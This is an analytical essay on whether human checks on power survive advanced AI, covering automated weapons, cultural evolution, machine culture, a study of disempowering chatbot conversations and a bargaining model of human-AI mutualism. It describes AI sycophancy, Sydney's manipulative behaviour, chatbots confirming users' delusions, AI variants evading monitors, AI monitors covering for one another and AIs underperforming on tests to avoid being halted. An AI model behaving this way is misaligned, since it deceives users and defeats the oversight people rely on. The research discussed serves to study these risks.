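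Davidson and colleagues call people's reluctance to follow unethical orders "a crucial check on power", but the historical record is mixed. In July 1942 the men of a German police battalion, most of them middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, received orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów in Poland. Their commander offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to do it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed about 1,500 people.

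Yet reluctance did have some effect, as Nazi leaders turned from shooting to gas partly because shooting was a strain on the men who did it. At the Treblinka camp, a few dozen German staff and about a hundred auxiliary guards killed some 800,000 people in little more than a year, and they forced Jewish prisoners to do much of the work. The killers' distress saved almost nobody, because gassing needed far fewer willing people.

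This is the most worrying precedent for automated weapons. People who would not shoot a child may agree to maintain a machine that does, and a ruler needs fewer people to maintain machines than to shoot. Still, the worst outcomes of the twentieth century happened with human soldiers and police, so machines would have to be very obedient to do worse by this measure. The clearest loss from automation would be in situations like Leipzig, where the enforcers had doubts and the commanders knew it.

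### Mechanics, and machines that refuse

Machines also need people. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock, counting pilots, mechanics and the analysts who watch the video. Drones also need fuel, spare parts and computer chips, often from other countries. Any of the people who operate, maintain or supply the drones could stop work.

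But a mechanic's refusal works slowly. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect at once, whereas drones may fly for weeks without maintenance, and a coup can be over in a few hours. So needing mechanics and suppliers would do little to stop someone from seizing power with machines. It would do more to limit how long they could keep it, at least until robots did the repairs, which Davidson and colleagues expect they eventually could.

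Engineers could also try to build weapons that refuse illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues recommend this, but they see several difficulties. Armies may not want machines that overrule a commander during a war. An AI system usually knows less about its situation than a soldier does, and a plotter could feed it false news. A plotter with a copy of the system could also try thousands of legal arguments on it until one worked, whereas a human officer would get suspicious after the second or third. In a constitutional crisis, even honest lawyers may disagree about whose orders are lawful.

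Copies of the same AI model would tend to answer the same order in the same way, like the commanders in the example who all copied one coin toss. If the model refused, the ruler would have no units, which is a much stronger check than Deng faced in 1989. If someone found wording that made one copy obey, the others would probably obey too. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several companies and to make sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several companies guards against a single hidden flaw, but it also lets a ruler turn to another company's machines if one company's refuse.

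An AI company has already refused a government in a similar way. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government told its agencies to stop using Claude. Within days OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic much as Deng replaced Xu, and whether the refusal had any effect depends on whether OpenAI keeps to those limits when the Pentagon asks it to drop them.

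## Customs that harm the people who carry them, and culture carried by machines

A soldier who refuses to fire on his neighbours usually learned that restraint long before he joined the army. Parents, priests, friends and films teach people what they may do to one another, and nobody decides the combined result. Kulveit and colleagues think culture has still served people fairly well, partly through the implicit alignment they also see in markets and states. A custom needs living people to carry it, so one that ruins its carriers should disappear with them.

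### How a custom spreads

In the best-known theory of cultural evolution, by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson, people copy each other's habits imperfectly, and some versions spread more than others. Natural selection works on genes in much the same way. A person gets genes once, from two parents, but can pick up habits from hundreds of people and drop them at any age, so culture can change much faster than genes.

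Some customs spread because they help the people who have them. A family that boils its drinking water loses fewer children, the children grow up to boil water too, and the neighbours may copy them. Other customs spread because they are attractive to copy or dangerous to refuse. A chain letter helps nobody, but people are told they will have bad luck if they don't send it on. People also copy the majority and those they admire, which is how many teenagers start smoking. And they punish people who behave differently, and enough punishment can keep almost any custom in place. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because a girl with natural feet might not find a husband. The binding left many of the girls barely able to walk.

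Competition between communities is supposed to limit how harmful customs can be. A community with a very damaging custom may die out or lose a war. Its members may also move to a community that is doing better or copy its customs. Moving and copying can change a custom within a generation, but copying helps only if people can tell which custom made the difference.

### Kuru

The Fore, who numbered about 12,000 in the 1950s, live in the highlands of Papua New Guinea. Until that decade, they and some of their neighbours mourned dead relatives by eating them. Early anthropologists thought they did it for the taste. *Mortuary rites of the South Fore and kuru* describes later work that stressed love for the dead and the belief that the rite helped free their spirits.

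Kuru probably began early in the twentieth century, when one person in the region developed a brain disease that arises by chance in about one person in a million each year. The relatives who ate the body caught it, and when they died, their own relatives caught it the same way. Most researchers now accept this origin, according to *The epidemiology of kuru* (Alpers, 2008). Kuru destroys the part of the brain that controls balance. Patients lose the ability to walk, then to sit up, and die about a year after falling ill.

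Doctors began counting kuru deaths in 1957, and over the next five years the disease killed about 1,000 of the region's roughly 40,000 people. Women and their children ate the bodies of the dead, while men rarely did and never ate the brain. Adult women therefore made up 60% of the early cases and adult men 2%. According to *The changing face of kuru*, the disease killed about a quarter of South Fore women in the 1950s and 1960s. *Kuru, the First Human Prion Disease* reports that there were about five men for every three women there, and that in some villages kuru killed up to 35 people in every 1,000 a year. If births only matched deaths from other causes, a village with that many kuru deaths would halve in about 20 years.

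The Fore had little chance of working out the cause, because people fell ill about 12 years after infection on average, and some after more than 50. Many Fore blamed sorcerers. Comparison with other communities would have misled them, because people outside the region also ate their dead without getting kuru. Scientists needed ten years and experiments on chimpanzees to establish how the disease spread.

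The custom ended because Australian officials, who governed the territory, banned it for reasons unrelated to kuru. The ban was one of their first acts on taking control of the area. Public feasts stopped by the mid-1950s and the practice died out by the early 1960s, several years before anyone could prove that it spread the disease. *A clinical study of kuru patients with long incubation periods* reports that none of the children born after 1959 to mothers with kuru caught it. Two people died of kuru in the five years before Alpers wrote.

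The death of communities might eventually have ended the rite in the worst villages, but it hadn't after at least 30 years. The rite ended because a colonial government, which the Fore hadn't chosen, deliberately stopped it, and this happened to save them from kuru.

### How often New Guinea clans disappeared

In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used anthropologists' reports from New Guinea, where small clans often fought, to estimate how fast competition between groups can change a custom. Turchin's *The New Guinea Puzzle* gives their main results. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans disappeared in each 25-year generation, depending on which people they belonged to, with a median of 16.7%. From rates like these, the three researchers estimated that a single useful custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups.

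Suppose nine clans in ten have a harmful custom. In each generation, 20% of the clans with the custom and 10% of those without it disappear, and the surviving clans take over the empty land in proportion to their numbers. It would take about 37 generations, or more than 900 years, for the custom to fall to one clan in ten. Even if clans without the custom never disappeared, it would take about 500 years.

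When a clan ended, most of its members scattered and joined other clans where they had relatives, and they could take their customs with them. Turchin adds that language groups died out far more slowly than clans, which is why New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. All 65 Fore villages had cases of kuru, as did parts of nine neighbouring language groups, so a widow who fled to another clan would probably have found the same funeral rites there.

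This evidence suggests that the limit on harm is real but works far too slowly to help anyone alive. The limit can explain why, after thousands of years, customs that destroy a community are rare, but a new one could do terrible damage for many generations before the limit took effect. So if AI removed this limit, people would lose little protection in the short run. They would lose much more if AI made it harder to notice and abandon customs that hurt them.

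### The Shakers

The Shakers, a Christian sect, have almost no one left to carry on their customs. Ann Lee brought eight followers from England to America in 1774. Shakers owned everything in common and forbade sex and marriage, so every new member had to come from outside. At their peak in the mid-nineteenth century, they probably numbered between 4,000 and 6,000. In recent years there have been two or three, at a village in Maine.

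If a sect has 4,000 members who stay for 20 years on average, it needs 200 newcomers a year to keep its size. The Shakers found them at religious revivals and by raising orphans. As the century went on, the revivals faded, orphanages took in more of the children, and young people could find work in towns. Most of the children the Shakers raised left when they grew up.

But it's hard to say that the Shakers' rule harmed them. They ate well and lived in clean houses, and the women avoided the danger of childbirth. Their way of life may have suited the people who chose it, yet it almost disappeared, while the Fore kept a rite that was killing them. A custom's survival depends on how many people carry it, which doesn't show how well off they are.

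A custom can also last for centuries by recruiting other people's children. The Catholic Church has required most of its priests to be celibate since the twelfth century, and it still has about 400,000 priests because families outside the priesthood supply recruits. The Jamaican estates bought captives to replace the people they worked to death. As long as replacements keep arriving, what happens to the current carriers puts little pressure on a custom or a business to change.

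### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that whatever once kept customs in check has already stopped working. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he says that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. They lived close to starvation, so a village that adopted a harmful custom soon suffered for it. These cultures tried not to change, and their surroundings changed slowly too, since the world economy took about a thousand years to double.

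All of this has since reversed. Governments merged the villages into one or two hundred national cultures, and the world's elites now share nearly a single culture. Because of wealth and peace, cultures rarely die. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who quickly change customs for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson compares this to driving ever faster down a winding road that the driver can barely see.

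Hanson's main example is falling birth rates, which he traces to about half a dozen cultural trends. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size. South Korea had 0.72 in 2023, which would make each generation about a third as large as the one before. He expects the world's population to fall and innovation to stop in 50 to 100 years. After that, religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would slowly take over. There are about 400,000 Amish in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. At that rate, they would reach 400 million in two centuries.

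The interviewer gives several reasons for doubt in a follow-up essay, *Considerations on Cultural Drift*. Population forecasts for the next two centuries are very unreliable. The claim about innovation comes from economic models, and Charles Jones, who wrote a central paper on them, says his results aren't a forecast. Boyd and Richerson, whose theory Hanson relies on, disagree with him here because they think universities and other specialised institutions have made progress much less dependent on the number of people. Boyd said that 10 billion people is a lot, and that he would be more worried at 100,000.

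Hanson also argues from biology that having many separate groups matters more than change within each group, because more of today's species descend from species in small, fragmented habitats such as coral reefs. A reader of his blog post *Cultural Network Structure* replied that most families of genes evolved in bacteria, which swap genes freely between species. Human cultures also borrow from each other all the time, so counting them may be a poor way to measure variety.

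The New Guinea figures support part of his argument. A process that takes 500 to 1,000 years to change one custom could just about have kept up with the world of 1700, but it is too slow for today's. But people now have other ways to find out what harms them, such as the medical research that explained kuru and linked smoking to cancer. I'm also not convinced that low birth rates are a harm in the way kuru was. Many women have fewer children because they can choose to. In many rich countries, people tell surveys they would like about two children and end up with fewer, which suggests some loss, but a much smaller one than the collapse Hanson predicts.

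Hanson accepts that cheap AI with human abilities would change his forecast, because machines could replace the missing people. This would also weaken the limit that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a culture could then survive without enough people to carry it.

### Text that models write and later models learn from

"Machine Culture", a 2023 paper by Levin Brinkmann and colleagues, argues that intelligent machines are changing every step of cultural evolution. Software generates new text, music and game strategies, which gives people more to copy. Chatbots pass on what they have learned to anyone who asks. Recommendation systems pick what people see, and therefore much of what they copy. The printing press also multiplied copies, but people still had to write the books and want to read them.

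Language models can also learn from each other, mostly by accident. A model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and the loop goes like this:

1. A chatbot writes something striking, and its user posts it online.
2. Other users and journalists write about it.
3. Another company collects the web pages and trains a new model on them.
4. The new model can now write in the same way if somebody prompts it to, and its users post the results.

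A pattern spreads through training data if each round of training leads to more pages showing it than the last. Suppose 1,000 pages in one model's training data show a certain persona. If the number of pages grows by 20% each round, there are about 6,200 after ten rounds, and if it shrinks by 20%, there are about 110. The persona's effect on people changes these numbers only if it changes how much they post, and an alarming persona may well get more attention than a pleasant one.

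Kulveit and colleagues give "Sydney" as an early example. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody, defensive or hostile. It told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. The conversations spread widely, and later models learned from text about them. A few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. Companies now usually train their products not to act like this.

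This is fairly weak evidence of a culture that machines keep alive. Llama can also imitate Dracula if asked, which doesn't mean that Dracula is spreading from model to model. People made Sydney famous, and they had to ask for the character to see it again. But the example does show that a character no author invented can enter the written record and become available to later models.

Training on model-written text also has a limit. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a model repeatedly trained on the previous version's output lost the rarer parts of what it had learned, and then its output stopped making sense. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval buildings produced a list of jackrabbits. Other researchers found that keeping human text in the training data can prevent this. So developers still need human writing, but they already have an enormous amount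 of it, and writers can't withhold what they have already published. Copyright gives writers some leverage. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books.

### Moltbook, personas and hidden traits

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. Within days it listed about 1.5 million agents. Some discussed a religion they called Crustafarianism, and others complained about their owners. Several commentators saw the beginnings of a machine society.

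The security company Wiz then found the forum's database open to anyone. It showed about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, or roughly 88 accounts each, and nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent. The researcher Ning Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents were acting independently. Most agents ran on software that activated them at regular intervals, so an account that posted at irregular times probably had a person prompting it. By this test, only about 15% of active agents looked clearly independent, and more than half showed signs of human direction. None of the six viral episodes Li traced began with a clearly independent agent.

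The timing test is rough, since a person can also write an agent's instructions and then leave it alone, which would make the human share larger than it looks. Moltbook was therefore mostly a place where people used agents to entertain or alarm other people. It still removed one step from the loop, since agents could read and reply to each other's posts on a public website without waiting for users to copy anything.

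Other personas have spread with far more human help. In 2025 many ChatGPT users came to believe that their chatbot had woken up. It had often taken a name and wrote about spirals and awakening. Adele Lopez, who collected cases on the forum LessWrong, described users posting "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same persona in other people's chatbots. The users' own chatbots often encouraged this. Seeds spread much like chain letters, but a chatbot can also discuss the user's doubts.

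A company can end such a thing quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind many of these conversations, within days because it flattered users too much. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August, it brought the model back for paying customers after many users objected. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day.

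Models can also pass on traits through text in which no reader would notice them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the model, without the owl instruction, on only the properly formatted lists. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. When the first model had learned harmful behaviour instead, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the copy still gave harmful answers about 10% of the time.

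The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it can't easily spread from one company's models to another's. It matters more within a company, because developers often train new models on text from their older ones. They can test the new model for bad behaviour, but they can't find the trait by reading the text, much as the Fore couldn't see what caused kuru.

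### Disempowering patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Much of this concerns unusual cases. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

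They call a person disempowered in a situation if their beliefs about it are false, if their judgements don't reflect their own values, or if they act against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, lead them to give jobs more weight than their own values would, or write a letter to the council for them that doesn't reflect their views.

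A conversation rarely shows what its user truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for this kind of harm. A small Claude model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of harm. It also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a user being in crisis or treating the chatbot as an authority. Software grouped the results and wrote summaries so the researchers didn't have to read private conversations.

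About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs, the most common of the severe harms. In a typical case, Claude confirmed a user's belief that relatives or government agents were persecuting them. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

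Some users were clearly harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in a way they regretted, often by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written. These users said things like "it wasn't me". These numbers are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never come back to say so.

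More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that small errors matter. If Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases of false belief would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues say the study gives a broad picture, not precise rates. It also covers only one company's product, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't show what months of use do to somebody.

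To look for a trend, they rated another 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Moderate or severe potential for harm became more common, especially from about June 2025. Conversations on risky subjects became more frequent, but the rate of potential harm also rose within those subjects. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have started clicking the buttons.

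Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. The approval rate was also above average when users had clearly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had clearly adopted a moral judgement that wasn't their own or acted against their values, and these users often said they regretted it. Ratings seem to reflect the harms people notice, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory generally doesn't notice the harm.

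These ratings matter because companies use similar feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models Anthropic uses in training on 360 invented conversations designed to tempt Claude into bad answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So this kind of training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't fix it.

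The people in these conversations usually asked for the verdict or the script, and some may have been glad to hand over a decision. Deferring to a doctor isn't harmful in itself, and the study doesn't count deferring to a chatbot as a harm either. But it does suggest that people can take part in every exchange without being the source of what they say. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If people who use AI write faster and win more arguments while saying things they don't quite believe, culture could move away from human values even though people still put their names on everything published.

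### Human text and human customers

One counterargument is that machine culture still depends on people. Models learn from human writing, so even their strangest personas are made of human ideas. Companies choose which models to release, and customers choose which to use. If most people hated a model, it would soon lose its users, and the company would then shut it down.

I think this is mostly right for now, and the new limit can work faster than the old one. The Fore rite spread kuru for at least 30 years, and competition between clans would have needed centuries to remove it, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in days. But customers enforce this limit through what they like, which can differ a lot from what is good for them. Cigarette companies had loyal customers, and users gave high ratings to many of the Claude.ai conversations that worried the researchers. A persona that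 badly hurts one user in 10,000 and pleases the rest loses its developer very few sales, although bad publicity or a lawsuit might make the company act.

The counterpoint weakens as agents do more of the reading as well as the writing. Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to favour whatever AI systems can easily process and pass on. They worry most about ideologies, because an ideology hostile to people has so far needed enough people to support it. They also describe a milder future in which human culture flourishes but loses influence. They compare it to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences but live in states that others run.

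A sect in the Shakers' position could leave AI agents running after its last member died. As long as a trust fund paid for the machines and their electricity, the agents could keep writing sermons, answering letters and looking for recruits, so the sect's teachings could circulate without any believers. Those teachings could harm only people who listened to the agents or depended on something the agents controlled.

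## A bargaining model of people and AI systems that need them less and less

Sermons that AI agents write for one another can do little harm while people own the land, the power stations and the machines. If AI systems came to control most of these, people would have to get their share from those systems, and the size of that share would depend partly on what the systems still needed from people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, a November 2026 preprint by the philosopher Aydin Mohseni, works out the share in a small mathematical model, the most exact statement of the dependence question so far. Other researchers have had little time to check it. Mohseni used Claude to help with the mathematics and the writing, and reviewed the proofs himself.

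Biologists call a relationship a mutualism if both partners do better than they would without each other. Mohseni asks whether people and AI could stay in a mutualism as AI becomes far more capable than people.

### What people had, and what they could fall back on

Imagine a fisherman who earns €100 a day from a river. A mining company arrives, the river fills with silt, and he can now earn only €40 by fishing. The company offers him a job at €60, and he takes it. Both sides prefer this deal to no deal, but he is €40 a day worse off than if the company had never come.

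In Mohseni's terms, the €100 is the fisherman's baseline, what he would have if the two sides had never met. The €40 is his disagreement point, what he gets if they fail to agree. A mutualism has to leave both sides above their baselines, but bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement points. AI systems could lower people's disagreement point without violence, for example by outbidding them for land and energy.

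Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI was mostly about whether the two would fight. Mohseni asks whether a peaceful deal would leave people better off than they were before AI.

### The quantities in the model

The model has two parties, people and AI, that divide one unit of resources. It requires only that AI systems behave as if they pursue goals, not that they have feelings or wishes.

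| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The share of resources people get; the AI gets the rest |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its full output it could produce without people, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything) |
| κ | The AI's capability: how much it could produce towards its own goal with all the resources and people's help |
| α | The AI's care for people, or alignment: the weight it puts on their payoff instead of its own goal, from 0 to 1 |
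| δ | The fraction of their pre-AI payoff that people lose if bargaining fails |
| γ | The fraction of its full output that the AI loses if bargaining fails |
| p | The AI's bargaining power, from 0 to 1 |

People's payoff from a share x of the world's resources is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of about 0.63. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people reach the same payoff with a share of 0.1, so by this measure they could give up nine-tenths of the world's resources and be as well off as before.

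The AI gets its full output only if people can keep up their work, their institutions and the infrastructure they run. They need a certain share for that too, 0.05 in the examples below.

### When exchange is enough

Suppose that the AI doesn't care about people at all (α = 0) and that its capability is 100. The main result then takes five steps:

1. If the AI works with people and leaves them a share x, it produces 100 × (1 − x).
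2. If it keeps everything and works alone, it produces 100 × θ.
3. So it gains from working with people only if x is less than 1 − θ.
4. People gain only if x is more than 0.1, and they can't do their work if x is less than 0.05.
5. A deal that benefits both sides therefore exists only if 1 − θ is larger than both 0.1 and 0.05, which means that θ has to be below 0.9.

In general, θ has to be below 1 minus the larger of the share people need to match their baseline and the share that sustains their work. Capability multiplies both of the AI's options by the same amount, so it cancels out. An AI a thousand times as capable would give up the same share if it depended on people just as much.

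| Independence θ | AI's output alone | Largest share it could give up without losing | People's payoff at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 95 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Above 0.95, an AI that didn't care about people would give them nothing, because the share needed to keep them working would be more than their work was worth to it. If several AI systems competed for people's help, they might bid people's shares up to those in the third column, but no higher.

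People could also use threats. If they could destroy 20 units of the AI's output, γ would be 0.2 at a capability of 100, and even a fully independent AI would give up a share of almost 0.2 to avoid the loss. The Maroons in Jamaica won their treaty in roughly this way. But if the AI's capability grew to 1,000 and people could still destroy only 20 units, γ would be 0.02, too little to secure the share of 0.1 they need. Mohseni doesn't count peace under threat as a mutualism, since the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

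### An AI that can afford to wait

The AI doesn't have to offer people as much as it could. Its offer depends on its bargaining power, which in the model includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. Mohseni uses the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, in which the parties settle on the deal that makes the product of their gains over their disagreement points as large as possible, and gives extra weight to the stronger side.

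Suppose θ is 0.5 and people would lose half of their baseline if talks failed. With equal bargaining power, people get a share of about 0.18 and a payoff of 0.84, well above their baseline. If the AI's bargaining power is 0.9 but it needs people just as much, people get a share of about 0.08 and a payoff of 0.54, which is below their baseline.

When the AI has all the bargaining power, it pays people just enough to keep them working. In the example this is a share of 0.05, which gives them about 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. They accept because refusing would leave them even worse off, assuming they would lose at least 38% of what they had before AI if bargaining broke down. If they would lose less, the AI would have to offer more. The result holds even when θ is 0 and the AI could produce nothing without people.

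This is a serious problem for the dependence reply. If Mohseni is right, being needed makes a good deal for people possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Mohseni follows one invented path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, along with what people would lose in a breakdown. Resources are three times as productive as before AI, so exchange could in principle protect people until θ reached 0.67, but people fall below their baseline at only about 0.34. He also tried 16,384 combinations of values. A deal that benefited both sides without relying on care was possible in 62% of them, but people ended up with one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely each outcome is in the real world.

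### Suppliers who undercut each other

So far the model has treated people as a single bargaining party, which they rarely are. Suppose an AI needs technicians for its chip factories and can hire them from either of two towns. Each town had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would get 0.3 without a deal. If one town asks for 0.6, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.59, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 0.3. Mohseni proves that when suppliers are identical, the price always falls to what they would get without a deal, however much the AI depends on the work. In Jamaica, planters could replace almost any enslaved worker with a new one, so their need for labour did the workers little good.

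The two towns could avoid this by bargaining together, as workers do in a union. A group that alone controls something the AI needs is in the same strong position. In one of Mohseni's calculations, the 5% of people who control the AI's computing and its supply chain stay above their baseline until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them. The other 95% fall below theirs much earlier unless the AI cares about them a great deal. When θ is 0.5, they need an α of 0.81. The groups differ because he assumes the 95% have less bargaining power and more to lose. With the small group's bargaining terms, they would also need no care when θ is 0.5.

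Some researchers want governments to control AI through chips and data centres. If this worked, whoever controlled the chips would have the leverage. Other people would benefit only if those controllers looked after them, as citizens of an oil state depend on a ruler who owns the wells.

### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once θ reaches 1, people add nothing to the AI's output, and any resources they use reduce it. The AI will leave them enough only if it cares about them. When its capability is 10, leaving people a share of 0.1 reduces its output by 1 unit and gives them a payoff of 0.63. The AI puts a weight of 1 − α on its output and α on their payoff, so it prefers leaving them this share to leaving them nothing only if 0.63α is more than 1 − α, which requires α to be above 0.61.

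In general α must be above κx ÷ (κx + 0.63), where x is the share people need to match their baseline. This bound doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain.

| Capability κ | Care needed if human productivity s stays at 10 | Care needed if s grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

In the middle column, people always need a share of 0.1, and a more capable AI gives up more output by leaving it to them. In the last column, better technology also reduces the share people need, to 0.01 at a capability of 100 and 0.001 at 1,000. The AI then always gives up 1 unit, so the care it needs stops rising. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the care needed in the middle column rises to about 0.73 at a capability of 10 and 0.96 at 100, but in the last column it still doesn't grow with capability.

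The individual numbers mean little, because α changes with the units used to measure the AI's output. The trend matters more, and it depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals, which is that as AI becomes more capable, extra resources become worth more and more to it relative to their worth to people. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible might fit, though one that wants to run a hospital well probably wouldn't. Mohseni argues that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use any amount. That is plausible, but nobody knows what goals very capable AI systems would have.

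An AI might also care about an imperfect measure of people's welfare, such as their ratings of its answers, rather than the welfare itself. In the model, an AI with α = 0.9 and a measure that is half accurate behaves like one with α = 0.82. Some Claude.ai users gave high ratings to conversations that seemed to mislead them, which suggests that the gap between ratings and welfare can be real.

### AI variants that keep more for themselves

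People copy, modify and retire AI systems, so alignment also has to survive competition between versions. Suppose each version grows in proportion to the resources it keeps. A version that cares about people leaves them 10% of the resources it handles and keeps 90%. A version that doesn't care keeps everything unless monitors catch it, in which case it loses half. If monitors catch it 30% of the time, it keeps 85% on average and dies out. If they catch it only 15% of the time, it keeps 92.5% on average and spreads, growing from 1% of the population to half in about 170 rounds.

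In general, caring versions last only if the average penalty for not caring at least equals the share they give away. The penalty can come from a monitor, a customer who leaves or a developer who retires the model. OpenAI imposed such a penalty when it withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o.

If AI systems do the monitoring, as they mostly do at Anthropic, the outcome depends on how common uncaring versions are at the start. Suppose the monitors would catch 30% of violations if all were honest, but uncaring monitors report nothing. Uncaring versions then die out if they start as less than a third of the population and take over if they start as more. Mohseni therefore wants monitors to come from outside the population they watch.

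A few AIs that care a lot about people wouldn't solve the problem. An AI that cares only a little can leave the giving to them and grow faster by keeping its resources. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to what they need to match their baseline, or lower.

This result assumes that versions which keep more resources spread faster. That assumption fits companies competing for money better than it fits developers choosing which model to release. Developers breed AI models somewhat as farmers breed animals, and they can deliberately select models that care about people if they can detect that care.

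### Stopping while people still can

People who expect to lose their leverage could stop AI development while they still have some. In Mohseni's model, they do this whenever they expect the later deal to be worse than the present one. Stopping can hurt both sides, because a more capable AI could produce enough to make both better off. But the AI can't credibly promise to share later, because by then nobody will be able to make it keep the promise.

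The problem gets worse if the AI cares somewhat about people. In one of his examples, if the AI doesn't care about them, people stop development in 65% of possible later situations even though both sides could have gained from continuing. With α at 0.8, they stop in 86%, because a caring AI gives them a better deal at the start, so they have more to lose by going on. The problem disappears only when α is above about 0.995. A binding promise would also solve it, but people would have to get the promise while they could still refuse to continue, much as Norway had its institutions before it had oil.

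People also have to know when to stop. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests, whether or not it cares about people, because a halted AI can't pursue any goal. Mohseni proves this for cases where an AI loses little by hiding its capability and highly capable systems aren't too common. He suggests tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still comes from people.

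### What is proved and what is assumed

The limit on exchange, the effect of bargaining power, the care needed at θ = 1 and the condition for uncaring versions to spread are theorems, so they hold in the model whatever happens in the world. The main proofs are short, and a reader who knows some algebra can follow the one about exchange.

The prediction that people will lose out depends on assumptions Mohseni states but doesn't prove. He assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it will also become more independent and gain bargaining power, that people will lose more from a breakdown in bargaining, and that the damage people can do will become small compared with what the AI produces. The assumption that AI will become more independent is the most important. The growing share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads is some evidence for it in one kind of work, but the company still needs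 people to run its data centres, make its chips and choose its problems. If new jobs for people kept appearing and θ settled at 0.8, exchange could in principle protect people indefinitely in the ten-times example.

The model also leaves out a lot. It compares people as a whole with the world before AI, so the payoff could be above 0.63 while many people were poorer, or below it while many were richer. AI may also stay a tool that does what its owners ask. In that case everyone else is bargaining with the owners, and α measures how much the owners care about them. This version fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because it doesn't require AI to have goals of its own.

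### Hanson's case for law

Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI will share their values. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), he says that when he asked his students what sort of robots they would like, most wanted ones that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. He thinks this is the wrong way to choose neighbours. Someone who had to move to another country would look for one where people were capable, traded fairly and left each other's property alone. That person wouldn't care much how the locals answered a survey on values.

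Hanson expects people and robots to be partners at first. Later, when robots are vastly more capable, people would be more like foreigners who retire to a rich country. They would have few skills to sell but would own property, and could live comfortably on "retirement income". This works if the robots keep peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. He doesn't rule out danger, and in a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he recommends that people and robots live mixed together so that many alliances include both.

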